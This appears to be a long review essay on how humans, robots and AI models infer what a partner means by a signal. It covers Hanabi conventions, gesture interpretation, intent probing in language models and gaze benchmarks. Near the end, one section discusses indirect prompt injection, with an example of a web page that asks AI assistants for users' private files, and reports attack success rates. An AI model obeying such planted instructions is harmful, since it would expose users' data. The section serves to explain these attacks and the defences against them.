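Stacy and her co-authors tested the model on a grid with up to nine objects, each with a colour and a shape. The signaler could walk to an object, name one colour or shape at no cost, or give up. The comparison models included an "acting" version of RSA, in which the signaler weighed walking against speaking but the receiver interpreted her word by pragmatic reasoning alone, and a "joint utility" version, in which the agents divided the objects between them by cost but did not choose their words pragmatically.

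In trials with nine objects where communication was the best option, the Imagined We pair earned on average 71.5 per cent of the highest possible score, compared with 19.4 per cent for joint utility and 3.7 per cent for RSA. RSA scored so low because its signaler expected the receiver to misunderstand and gave up on signaling. The joint-utility signaler continued to signal, but the receiver often went to the wrong object.

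With six objects, the Imagined We's most complex pair of agents still did 19 or 25 per cent better than its simplest, depending on where a barrier stood. But even the simplest pair earned 78 and 64 per cent of the possible score in the two layouts, while the most complex RSA pair earned 50 and 45 per cent. Both models did worst when a signaler who expected a sophisticated receiver was paired with a literal one. An agent that overestimates its partner can therefore do worse than one that reasons less.

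Stacy and colleagues conclude that reasoning about shared costs can replace much of the recursion. The results support this, but they do not show that the agents need to imagine a joint mind. The RSA signaler considered walking to the object herself, but the receiver did not take that option into account. A receiver who did would also infer that she had not asked for the circle, since she could easily have fetched it herself. A fair comparison would use an RSA receiver who knows all the signaler's options.

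The model also avoids the regress partly by assumption. Both agents know almost everything about the grid except the target, and each correctly assumes that the other is reasoning from the same shared information. The grid simulations had no human partners, whose idea of what "we" know might differ from the agent's, although an earlier paper, Stacy, Zhao and colleagues' *Intuitive Signaling Through an "Imagined We"*, applied the framework to two psychology experiments. An agent that imagines only one shared mind also cannot represent a case where both people know something but one of them is pretending not to. It could learn from the younger hunter's partner that prey was near, but it could not represent what the older man was hiding.

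## Fixed rules and learned conventions for reading a partner

The agents described so far mostly interpret a cue by considering why a partner would choose it. But a robot can fetch the right spoon without inferring that anyone meant to tell it something. An agent can apply a fixed formula to a gesture, learn a code by training with its partner, or ignore the partner's reasons and keep only the facts. These methods all avoid some of the work of inferring intentions, but they fail in different situations.

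### A gesture as a sensor reading

Whitney, Rosen and colleagues (2017) built a robot that hands people objects from a table (*Reducing Errors in Object-Fetching Interactions through Social Feedback*). Its POMDP treats the item the person wants as the hidden state, and speech and pointing as noisy evidence of that state, much as the smell of the Wumpus is noisy evidence of where it is for the hunter.

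For pointing, the input is the line from the person's head through the wrist, which a depth camera tracks. If θ is the angle between that line and the direction of item *i*, the likelihood of the gesture *g* is

- *P*(*g* | *i*) = 0.1 × *N*(θ; 0, 0.15²) if the person points
- *P*(*g* | *i*) = 0.9 if the person doesn't point

*N* is a bell curve centred on the item, with a standard deviation of 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees. Whitney and colleagues chose these numbers with the help of a small pilot study. The robot multiplies the result by the likelihood of the person's words and by its previous belief.

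The formula handles noise well. In one test layout, neighbouring items were 45 centimetres apart and the person stood 1.22 metres away. From the person's position, the items are about 21 degrees apart, so pointing straight at one favours it over its neighbour by roughly 20 to 1. In a more crowded layout, with items 15 centimetres apart and the person 3.2 metres away, the same gesture favours the right item by only about 1.05 to 1, and the robot correctly remains uncertain.

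When it is unsure, the robot can point at an item and ask, "This one?" It loses 6 points for asking, gains 10 for handing over the right item and loses 12.5 for handing over the wrong one. Sixteen people made 54 requests each. In the crowded layout, the robot was significantly more accurate than a version that never asked, and about a second faster than one that always asked. Asking every time was also risky because the speech recogniser sometimes transcribed "yes" as "hand".

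The robot assumes that people are cooperating when it interprets their answers, but not when it interprets their gestures. It expects them to answer its questions truthfully 99 per cent of the time. If someone wants a marker and says "no" to one of the two on the table, it infers that they want the other. Not pointing, however, has a likelihood of 0.9 whichever item the person wants, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule and the robot learns nothing from it. But someone who asks for "the spoon" without pointing, when there are two spoons, may think it obvious which one they mean. Unlike the robot, the hunter in the Wumpus example could learn from his guide's silence.

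The formula also assumes that people point at what they want. A customer who points at an empty cup to ask for coffee would get the cup. The robot counts any arm aligned with an item to within 0.3 radians (17 degrees) as pointing, so it could mistake a stretch for a request.

In *LEGS-POMDP*, He, Tellex and Liu (2026) use a similar likelihood for a four-legged robot that searches a larger space. They average the lines from the eye, shoulder and elbow to the wrist. On recordings of people pointing, this average was off by 14.4 degrees, compared with 17.0 for the best single line. They also ran simulated searches in which the person's input was wrong.

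| Input to the robot | Searches that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Correct gesture | 62% |
| Correct words | 71% |
| Correct gesture and words | 89% |
| Wrong gesture | 17% |
| Wrong words | 9% |
| Conflicting gesture and words | 2% |

A wrong gesture was much worse than none because the formula assumes that the arm, however unsteady, is always pointing at the target. With Whitney and colleagues' figures, a single reading makes an item on the line nearly 40 billion times as likely as one 60 degrees away. If the robot allowed a 5 per cent chance that the arm was pointing in a random direction, the ratio would be only about 300 to 1, and other evidence could overturn it. Even that small change would require the robot to consider whether the person meant the gesture for it.

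### Learning a convention by training together

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. The team tries to build each colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores a point per card, for a maximum of 25. A hint names a colour or a number and picks out every card in a partner's hand that matches it. Hints are limited, and three wrong plays end the game, usually with a score of zero.

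Suppose your partner opens by telling you that one of your cards is red. The rules forbid false hints, so the card is red whatever your partner's reasons were. If you can see no other red cards, the chance that yours is a red 1, the only red card you could safely play, is 3 in 10. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that what the hint literally says would be just as meaningful from a random player. They distinguish this from what you can learn from your partner's choosing that hint over another action.

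Now suppose you and your partner have agreed that a colour hint means "play this card". If your partner would give the hint 95 per cent of the time when the card is a red 1 and 2 per cent of the time when it isn't, the products are 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 and 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014. The chance of a red 1 rises from 30 to about 95 per cent.

The Bayesian Action Decoder, or BAD, lets agents develop such conventions by trial and error. It works as follows.

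1. Every player calculates the same *public belief*, which gives the probability of each possible hand based only on what everyone knows.
2. A shared neural network uses this belief to choose a plan for the player whose turn it is. The plan lists an action for every set of cards she might see. The others know the plan too, because they run the same network with the same random seed.
3. The player looks up the cards she actually sees and takes the listed action.
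4. Everyone rules out the cards for which the plan lists a different action. If *f* is what she might see, *u* is her action and π̂ is the plan, then *P*(*f* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*f*) when π̂(*f*) = *u*, and 0 otherwise.
5. Training reinforces the plans that lead to higher scores, so the agents come to choose plans whose actions are informative.

A two-player game starts with about 62 trillion possible pairs of hands, so the agents cannot compute the update exactly. They track each card separately and estimate the update from thousands of sampled hands.

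BAD averaged 24.17 points in 100,000 two-player games and scored a perfect 25 in almost 60 per cent of them. In one of its conventions, a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner should play its newest card, and the partner did so more than 80 per cent of the time. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of the information the agents had about their cards came from conventions, and the rest from the literal content of hints and from counting cards.

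Foerster and colleagues compare the fourth step to human theory of mind, since the agent infers which cards would have led its partner to act that way. But the agent does this by looking up the partner's choice in a plan they both already have, as Paul Revere could do with the sexton's lanterns, so it doesn't have to work out what the partner wants or believes.

The method fails when the partner follows a different plan. Depending on chance events early in training, a pair could instead learn that "red" means "discard your oldest card". *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of agents that use "blue" to mean "play your leftmost card", which doesn't help with an unfamiliar partner. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, measured this problem in the Simplified Action Decoder, a later method that also trains agents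 with copies of themselves. Its agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from separate training runs.

### Ignoring why a partner acted

Hu and colleagues' method, off-belief learning, prevents such codes from forming by training the agent to act as if a fixed, simple policy had produced all its partner's past moves.

1. Choose the simple policy, π₀. The usual choice is to pick moves at random.
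2. Train a model to predict a player's hidden cards from what she has seen, assuming that everyone has followed π₀ so far.
3. At each turn in training, draw a possible hand from this model and imagine that the player holds it.
4. Try an action in the imagined game, let the partner reply with the current version of the new policy, π₁, and estimate the total reward, *Q*.
5. Adjust π₁ to favour actions with a higher *Q*, using the softmax rule π₁(*a* | τ) ∝ exp(*Q*(*a* | τ)/*T*). Here τ is everything the player has seen and done, and a lower *T* makes her stick more closely to the best action.
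6. To add a level, put π₁ in the place of π₀ and repeat.

The agent can't infer a motive from a random player's hint, so after "red" the chance of a red 1 stays at 30 per cent. However, it can still give hints on purpose, because it expects its partner to use π₁ from now on and so to act sensibly on any facts the agent reveals.

A small game shows why agents need different assumptions about the past and the future. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. She can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal, or end the game for 1 point. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns half a point.

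Agents that train together use the light and earn 10 points. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from separate runs, about half the pairs disagreed about what the light meant and lost 10. An agent trained to respond to a completely random partner ends the game at once, because a random Bob would not use what he saw even with a clear view of the animal. The off-belief agent expects Bob to ignore the light but to use what he sees, so it removes the barrier and earns 10 − 5 = 5 points with any sensible partner. Using the light has a higher expected score than removing the barrier only if Alice is more than 75 per cent sure that Bob shares her code.

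Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ and *T* allow only one π₁, so separately trained agents should end up playing the same way, and in two-player Hanabi they nearly did. In the table, "Clone Bot" is an agent trained to imitate people's games on an online board-game site, and "other-play" is an earlier method that stops agents from basing conventions on interchangeable features, such as the cards' colours.

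| Method | With itself | With a separately trained copy | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The first level shows how well a team can play using facts alone. The agent knew the colour and number of more than 60 per cent of the cards it played for certain. From level 2 onwards, the agent again draws conclusions from its partner's choices. At level 2, it assumes that its partner's past moves came from a level-1 player, who shares useful facts and takes good opportunities. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner can see a reason not to make it. Conventions return one level at a time, each based on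 what would have been useful at the level below. Hu and colleagues compare this to the literal and pragmatic listeners of RSA.

Whether more levels help depends on the partner. With an agent that relies on colour hints, the score rose from 13.2 at level 1 to 21.8 at level 4. With one that relies on number hints, it peaked at 16.0 at level 2 and fell to 14.5 at level 4. The scores with Clone Bot also partly reflect its own weakness. In three-player games, it scored only 17.5 points with copies of itself, compared with 14.1 with the best off-belief agent.

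### What each approach costs

The approaches can be compared with the intention inference of Jiang and colleagues, though not by score, because researchers tested them on different tasks.

| Approach | Needed beforehand | Main computation | Results with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | A few numbers from a pilot study | One formula per item, plus planning when to ask | Across all versions, the robot chose the right item for 88% of requests in the crowded layout and 98% in the other |
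| Learned convention | Billions of training steps with the same partner | Checking thousands of possible hands after each move | Scores close to zero for a similar method |
| Off-belief learning | Simulated games, but no human data | Training a new belief model and policy for each level | 23.8 points with separately trained copies, 16.8 with an imitation of people |
| Intention inference | A model of the task and of what the partner knows and wants | Predicting how each signal would change the receiver's actions in each possible state | Untested in the Wumpus games, where both agents used the same model |

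A learned convention is hard to beat when the partner never changes, because it can use any available action to convey information. A sensor formula is enough when people nearly always point at the thing they want. Intention inference should have the advantage when a partner uses a familiar gesture in a new situation, since the agent can calculate a new likelihood without more training. But intention inference is hard to compute. Jiang and colleagues had to use an approximate planning method even for a map with three possible locations for the Wumpus, and Hanabi has trillions of possible hands.

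### Unfamiliar partners in 2025 and 2026

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) gives researchers a harder test of whether agents can play Hanabi with people. Dizdarević and colleagues trained stand-ins for human players on more than 147,000 games from an online community. The stand-ins first learned to imitate people, then improved by playing with copies of themselves, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. Other researchers can test an agent in 1,000 games with the stand-ins but get only 3,079 human games to learn from. Dizdarević and colleagues tried several existing methods, including off-belief learning, and concluded that building agents that play well with people is still very difficult.

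The human players don't rely on inferring intentions from scratch either. They follow the "H-group conventions", strategies that community members learn and combine. They averaged 23.4 points in the two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. An agent that is good at working out what a newcomer means could still do badly with these players because it doesn't know their conventions.

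Language models start with some knowledge of human conventions. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models in Hanabi teams of two to five. The best models, which reason at length before answering, averaged about 15 to 18 points when the prompt listed what each player could deduce about the cards. Experienced people score roughly 18 to 23. When four of the best models had to track the deductions themselves, their averages fell by 1.2 to 3.7 points. Developers have since released stronger models.

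Scores did not collapse in mixed teams, as they do when separately trained Hanabi agents play together. Teams of only OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 11.3 points, and replacing one member with the stronger Grok 3 Mini raised the score by about 1.7. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the scoring was lenient because teams that lost all their lives kept their points. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) note in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* that the best specialised methods score above 24 with unfamiliar partners, even though they get zero for games in which they lose all their lives.

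Hayler and colleagues also had language models play the cat-and-dog game. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean "cat", but in one game its partner, GPT-5.2, decided that the "natural convention" was "light on = dog". Gemini had noted in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, but used one anyway to avoid paying to remove the barrier. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed it.

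GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the barrier in about 5 per cent of games, down from about 75 per cent, and switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Newer models were not reliably better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the barrier more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

The same kind of mistake caused most of the failures in a smaller version of Hanabi. Typically, the player who received a hint assumed that it marked cards to be played, but the player who gave it was not following that rule. The models did much better in a guessing game where the features of the cards favoured one reading of a hint, matching human players and using the same strategies.

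As a remedy, Hayler and colleagues told models in the prompt to avoid any convention that they could swap for an equally good one. Failures became less common in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But the instruction also made models choose the safe option in games where they had time to establish a code with their partner. Off-belief learning would have the same problem, because it reinterprets everything the partner has done so far as if π₀ had produced it.

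Jung (2026), in *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, proposes relying less on inference and more on interaction. In Jung's view, a wave has no fixed meaning for a robot to decode. It becomes a greeting when the other person responds to it as one, so robots should learn how to keep an interaction going and repair misunderstandings. Whitney and colleagues' robot does a little of this when it asks "This one?", which made it more accurate where pointing was ambiguous. But a robot can repair a misunderstanding only if it gets another turn. Bob has a single guess, and if he misreads the light, the pair has lost 10 points by the time he learns what Alice meant by it.

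## Language and vision models as readers of intended messages

People write most of the text that a language model receives, so the model, unlike someone watching a waving hand, seldom has to infer whether anyone meant anything by it. It still has to infer what the sender wants and whether the sender is addressing it. Models that take images and video also have to infer what an arm or a pair of eyes is directed at.

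### Praise or criticism for a birdhouse

Suppose someone writes to an assistant, "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." She may want praise or criticism. In *They Infer What You Meant* (July 2026), Kwon looked for this difference inside six small open-weight models: three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.

A language model processes text in layers, each of which turns it into long lists of numbers. Kwon recorded these numbers just before the model would begin its reply, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the sender wanted recognition or an evaluation. The messages described 60 objects and ended in the same words for both intents, so only the opening differed. A sender who wanted recognition might open by saying she was proud of the object, while one who wanted an evaluation might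 ask the model to be blunt.

Each intent was phrased in eight ways. The probe was trained on seven pairs of phrasings and tested on messages that used the eighth. A classifier that only counted words got 48 per cent right, which is about chance. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, the probe got 74 per cent right at layer 6, 94 per cent at layer 18 and 100 per cent at layer 24. It also reached 100 per cent in the other five models. It reached 99 per cent in versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B that had not yet been trained as assistants, so those models had learned the distinction from predicting text.

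"Be blunt" is a request and "I'm proud of this one" isn't, so the probe might have detected only whether the sender had made a request. Kwon tested four of the models on messages where both kinds included a request, such as a plea to just celebrate. The probe's accuracy stayed between 89 and 100 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for counting words.

These senders say what they want, so the model has little to infer. In a harder version, the sender mentions only that the object is a birthday present for her mother or that it is going in her portfolio. The probe's accuracy was 87 to 95 per cent, but counting words now achieved 65 per cent. Birthdays are also a warmer subject than portfolios, so Kwon checked whether the probe was just measuring warmth by training it on warm messages and testing it on neutral ones. It got 83 per cent right in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B,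 where chance was 50 per cent. The evidence that models represent an unstated intent is therefore weaker than the evidence that they represent a stated one.

### From representing an intent to acting on it

The models' replies did not always reflect what the probe could detect. Kwon counted a reply as honouring a wish for recognition if it offered no feedback. By default, Qwen2.5-3B offered feedback to about a third of the people who had not asked for any.

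To test whether the internal activity could change the reply, Kwon *steered* the models. The probe separates the two intents along a direction in the space of possible activity. Steering pushes the activity in that direction at one layer while the model writes. The table shows how often each model honoured a wish for recognition.

| Model | By default | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
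| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The improvement is clear only in the first three models, since the others had little room to improve. The scores were based on phrases that offer feedback, but they agreed well with the judgments of three people (including Kwon) who read 60 replies without knowing which came from a steered model.

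A hard enough push in any direction might disturb a model's replies, so Kwon compared the learned direction with 48 random ones. In Qwen2.5-3B, pushing towards "evaluate" produced feedback in 17 of 24 replies and pushing towards "recognise" produced it in 3, a difference of 14. The largest difference for a random direction was 13. In Qwen2.5-7B, the difference was 16 for the learned direction and 15 for the best random one. Most random directions had much smaller effects, so the learned direction is unusual, but it was only slightly stronger than the best random one in each model.

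It is also unclear what the direction does. When Kwon applied the same push while the models answered people who had asked for criticism, the share of replies with feedback fell from 77 to 7 per cent in one of the two smaller Qwen models, from 80 to 12 per cent in the other, and from 68 to 42 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. A direction that simply suppressed feedback would have much the same effect. Kwon argues against this reading because the direction is nearly at right angles to one fitted only to whether replies contained feedback. But two noisy estimates of the same direction can look unrelated in a space with thousands of dimensions, and Kwon acknowledges that the second estimate was noisy.

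Steering shows that this kind of activity can change a reply, but not that the model normally relies on it. A stronger test would remove the direction from a model that already withholds unwanted feedback, such as Phi-3.5-mini, and check whether it starts giving that feedback.

Kwon also finds that intent can be read at an earlier layer than the one where steering takes full effect. In Qwen2.5-3B, the intent was fully readable at layer 24, but steering there left honouring at 67 per cent, while steering at layer 28 raised it to 100 per cent. The model might therefore represent the intent before using it to shape the reply. Kwon notes that features which models do act on often show the same order, so this gap is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong.

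Qwen2.5-3B's rate of honouring rose from 65 to 93 per cent, closing most of the gap, when it was told explicitly what such senders want. A vaguer instruction to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the rate to 45 per cent, apparently because the model took it as encouragement to help.

The finding about representation held in more cases than the finding about behaviour. The larger Qwen2.5-32B also represented the intent, and it acted on that intent 78 per cent of the time without steering. When the contrast was instead between senders who want support and senders who want a solution, the probe was 71 to 86 per cent accurate, but steering worked no better than random perturbations. Only the leading developers can repeat the experiment on their strongest models, because it requires access to the models' internal activations.

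Even a perfect probe would not show that a model recognises a communicative intention in Grice's sense. The fact that the birdhouse is a present for the sender's mother is evidence of what reply the sender would like, whether or not she mentioned it for that reason. An experimenter could test whether the model recognises her intention by putting the same fact in a calendar the assistant can read, instead of in her message. If the model's activity and reply stayed the same, it would be treating her remark as evidence about her wishes. If the remark had more effect because she chose to make it, the model would be doing something closer to what the younger hunter does.

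### Meaning beyond the words

Other researchers test only the models' answers. *DRInQ* (2026) covers questions that people use to do something other than ask, such as comment or insult, and varies the context to see whether the interpretation changes. People averaged 89 per cent, while most of the twelve models tested, from five families, scored around 60. Versions of GPT and DeepSeek designed to reason before answering did better than the chat versions.

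The models usually found the relevant cues but drew conclusions that were too strong, endorsing readings that were only possible. An RSA listener makes a similar mistake if it assumes the speaker chose her words more carefully than she did.

Some failures may occur because the model doesn't use an ability it has. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding an account of Grice's theory to the prompt improved the scores of every model tested. Microsoft's phi-4 gained 9.6 percentage points over the better of two ordinary prompts, and the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose above the human score. But a prompt about implied meaning also gives the model reason to expect one. The gain could partly come from this expectation, which is similar to how people in the gesture experiments knew to expect signals. A model that reads implications into plain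 remarks would do well on such a test but badly in ordinary conversation.

In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) tried to write stories in which the right reading of an utterance depends on what the speaker believes. In one story, someone asks "Can you open the window?" when the handle is broken. If she doesn't know it is broken, she is making a request, and the listener should tell her that the window won't open. If both people know, and each knows that the other knows, Lombardi and Lenci expect the question to be read literally, as asking whether the window can be opened anyway.

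They built 200 simulations of this kind and had GPT-4o-mini choose what the listener would do next from four options. It often chose actions that did not fit the characters' beliefs. They ran the test in November 2024, on a small model that OpenAI has long since replaced. Their expected answers are also debatable, since someone who knows the handle is broken may still be asking a stronger person to try.

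### Finding what someone is pointing at

To interpret pointing, a model has to find the object before it can consider why someone pointed at it. Most recent benchmarks focus on finding the object. *Beyond Language* (2026), for instance, prompts models to return only the coordinates of a box around the object, and one of its prompts includes the instruction "do not reason".

In *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested models on images from the viewpoint of someone wearing smart glasses who points at something and asks about it. They used about 10,600 questions about simulated scenes, mostly for training, and 1,162 about real scenes.

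They also classified 400 wrong answers by Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL-8B. Most often, the model chose something next to the finger, or ignored the hand and chose whatever stood out. Less often, it found the right object but reasoned badly about it. In one photograph, the wearer points at a white jacket, but the finger appears closer to a brown one in the flat image. Both models answered about the brown jacket.

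Training on the simulated scenes raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the real ones from 58 to 72 per cent. In *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, Choi, Miles and colleagues (2026) instead gave a model the three-dimensional positions of 21 points on the hand as an extra input. Their model scored 68.1 per cent on questions about real videos, 5.4 points ahead of the best existing model they tested. Like the object-fetching robot built by Whitney and colleagues, the model receives the geometry of the gesture separately, so it doesn't have to extract it from the picture.

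Speakers can also identify an object by depicting it with their hands. *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue* (2026) reports that models trained to interpret such gestures recovered much of what speakers were referring to from the gestures alone. The gestures helped most where the words were most ambiguous.

Models do even worse with gaze. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, photographed a person looking at one of two to four objects on a table. In some photographs, his head faced one object while his eyes were on another. When these photographs showed three or four objects, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL-30B chose the object in front of his face more often than the one he was looking at. Larger or sharper images did not help GPT-5.2. *VL4Gaze* (2025) likewise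 found that even large models could not reliably follow a gaze unless they had been trained to.

In *GRASP*, Kim, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked who was looking at or gesturing towards whom in videos of groups. The table gives overall scores on the three benchmarks. The human gaze scores come from a pilot set of photographs of similar difficulty.

| Benchmark | People | Models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
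| Questions about an object someone points at (Li and colleagues) | 95.9% | Gemini 3 Pro 62.3%, GPT-5.2 Instant 59.3% | 30.2% |
| Object someone is looking at, out of 2, 3 or 4 (Zhang and colleagues) | 94%, 88%, 76% | GPT-5.2: 64%, 46%, 31% | 50%, 33%, 25% |
| Looks and gestures in groups (Kim and colleagues) | – | Gemini 3.1 Pro 50.5%, GPT-5.4 43.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 37.0% | – |

Gemini's lead in the last row may be partly an artefact. Kim and colleagues used a Gemini model to label the gestures and a closed Google model to write the questions, so errors that Gemini models share could count as correct answers. Developers have released newer models since these tests.

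Kim and colleagues put reaching in the same category as pointing and showing. This does no harm when the task is to recognise who is involved with what. But a reach can be purely instrumental, and the difference between an instrumental reach and a communicative gesture decided whether Hare and Tomasello's chimpanzees found the food. A model could score perfectly on these questions without distinguishing a person who wants a cup from a person who wants somebody else to notice it.

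### Working out why

In the smart-glasses tests, the wearer's question largely explains the gesture. Someone who points at a coffee machine and asks "How do I use this?" has said what she wants to know, so the gesture only has to show which object she means. The older hunter said nothing, so his companion had to infer the reason for the gesture as well as its object.

*Mind the Motions* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing this. Its videos cover 222 kinds of non-verbal cue, paired with 397 states of mind that could explain them. Compared with people, the AI systems tested were much worse at detecting the cues and read too much into them when explaining them. But body language includes many cues that nobody intends as messages. A system can explain a nervous fidget well by treating it as a natural sign, like spots that mean measles.

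There are human and model scores for finding the object someone points at, but no comparable scores for working out why they pointed. A benchmark could borrow the design that Liebal and colleagues used with infants, keeping the picture the same and changing what the two people had been doing together. When the chef points at the cookware cabinet, the right answer would be a knife after one conversation and a mixer after another. The experimenters could also name the cabinet in words, to test whether a model that cannot follow a pointing finger can still work out why the chef pointed.

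### Instructions written for someone else

An assistant that reads web pages, emails and the output of other programs comes across many imperative sentences. It has to separate three questions that usually go together in conversation: whether the sentence is communication, whether it is addressed to the assistant, and whether the assistant should obey it.

| Sentence | Is it communication? | Is the assistant the audience? | Should the assistant obey it? |
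|---|---|---|---|
| "Send Dana the form by Friday", in an email from the user's manager | Yes | No, the user is | No, but it should tell the user about the deadline |
| "Preheat the oven", on a recipe page | Yes | No, whoever is cooking is | No |
| "Try again in 60 seconds", in an error message from a tool | At one remove, through the programmer who wrote it | Yes, as the tool's current user | It has no duty to, but waiting probably serves the user's task |
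| A request for the user's private files, on a page written for AI assistants to read | Yes | Yes | No |

The last case shows why recognising an intention is not enough. The author's request and the policeman's wave both meet all of Grice's conditions, but a driver stops for the wave because the police have the authority to direct traffic. If a stranger waved in the same way for no evident reason, the driver could understand him and still drive on.

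Leading developers decide whether a model should follow an instruction mainly by where the instruction comes from. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its published rules for how its models should behave, gives no authority by default to instructions in quoted text, attached files or tool outputs. Models should treat them as information. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models takes the same position. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should consider that the email contains them when deciding how to help.

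Under these rules, the assistant treats an embedded command as evidence. The manager's sentence is evidence that the form is due, and the request for private files is evidence that the page is hostile. The assistant can therefore be safe without first deciding whom the author was addressing, though it still needs to decide that to be useful. If the user says "Do what my manager asks in this email", she authorizes the assistant to follow the manager's requests, but presumably not a line further down that somebody else added.

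Here, the model should represent what the author wants without acting on it. In the birdhouse critiques, by contrast, the models represented what the sender wanted, and Kwon wanted them to act on it. Training a model to respond more to the intentions behind a text could make it more likely to act on the author's wishes when it should not, unless it also learns whose intentions to act on.

In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in material that an assistant will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that planted instructions had succeeded in 23.6 per cent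 of tests on its browser assistant without special safeguards, and 11.2 per cent with them. That November, it reported a rate of about 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 on a newer test.

These rates describe deliberate attacks, so an assistant reading ordinary pages will fail far less often. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

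The rates also count only one kind of mistake, following a planted instruction. An assistant that ignored every imperative sentence it read would never make that mistake, but it would also fail to follow the steps in an installation guide when a user asked it to. A fair test would therefore mix planted instructions with ones the user wants followed, and count both how often the assistant follows the first kind and how often it ignores the second.

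## Whether a signal is more than evidence, and whether a machine can receive one

An assistant that follows its developers' rules treats a stranger's command as evidence of what the stranger wants. A reductionist about signals holds that every receiver treats signals in much the same way. The younger hunter updates on his companion's gesture by Bayes' rule, as he would on a footprint, and so do the receivers in the formal models of words, pointing and demonstrations. The likelihood describes a person's choice instead of a physical process, but on this view that only makes a signal an unusual kind of evidence. "Evidence" here means, broadly, anything that should change a belief, whether or not somebody meant it.

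### What a model of the signaler adds

The younger hunter put the probability of prey at 0.23 after seeing the branch. The table uses more invented figures to show what he should believe next in four situations.

| Situation | Likelihood if prey is near | Likelihood if not | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend who knows where the prey is points | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| The same friend sees the branch and doesn't point | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
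| A friend who is only guessing points | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| A rival who knows, and wants the prey for himself, points | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.02 |

Three of the rows contain the same gesture at the same branch. The hunter can work out the likelihoods from what his partner knows and wants, so he doesn't need separate experience with each kind of partner. He can also adapt to a new purpose without further learning. For example, if the two men had finished hunting and were looking for the way home, pointing at a broken branch would more likely mean that they had passed it before.

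These are advantages over a fixed table of likelihoods, but they don't show that signals are something other than evidence. A tracker also learns from missing footprints, and he reads a trail better if he knows that deer go to the river at dusk. More unusually, a signal's likelihood depends on the receiver's own beliefs, as in the Wumpus games, whereas a deer unaware of the tracker leaves the same prints whatever he thinks. This makes the likelihood harder to calculate, but the receiver still puts it into the same rule.

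### Believing a person

The main opposition comes from the philosophy of testimony, which studies how we learn from what others tell us. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, a central question in the field is whether testimony is a basic source of justification or reduces to others such as perception, memory and inference. Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) argues that a speaker who tells us something gives us a reason to believe it that is essentially different from ordinary evidence. Her words give us this reason because she openly takes responsibility for their truth, so we believe *her* and not just her statement.

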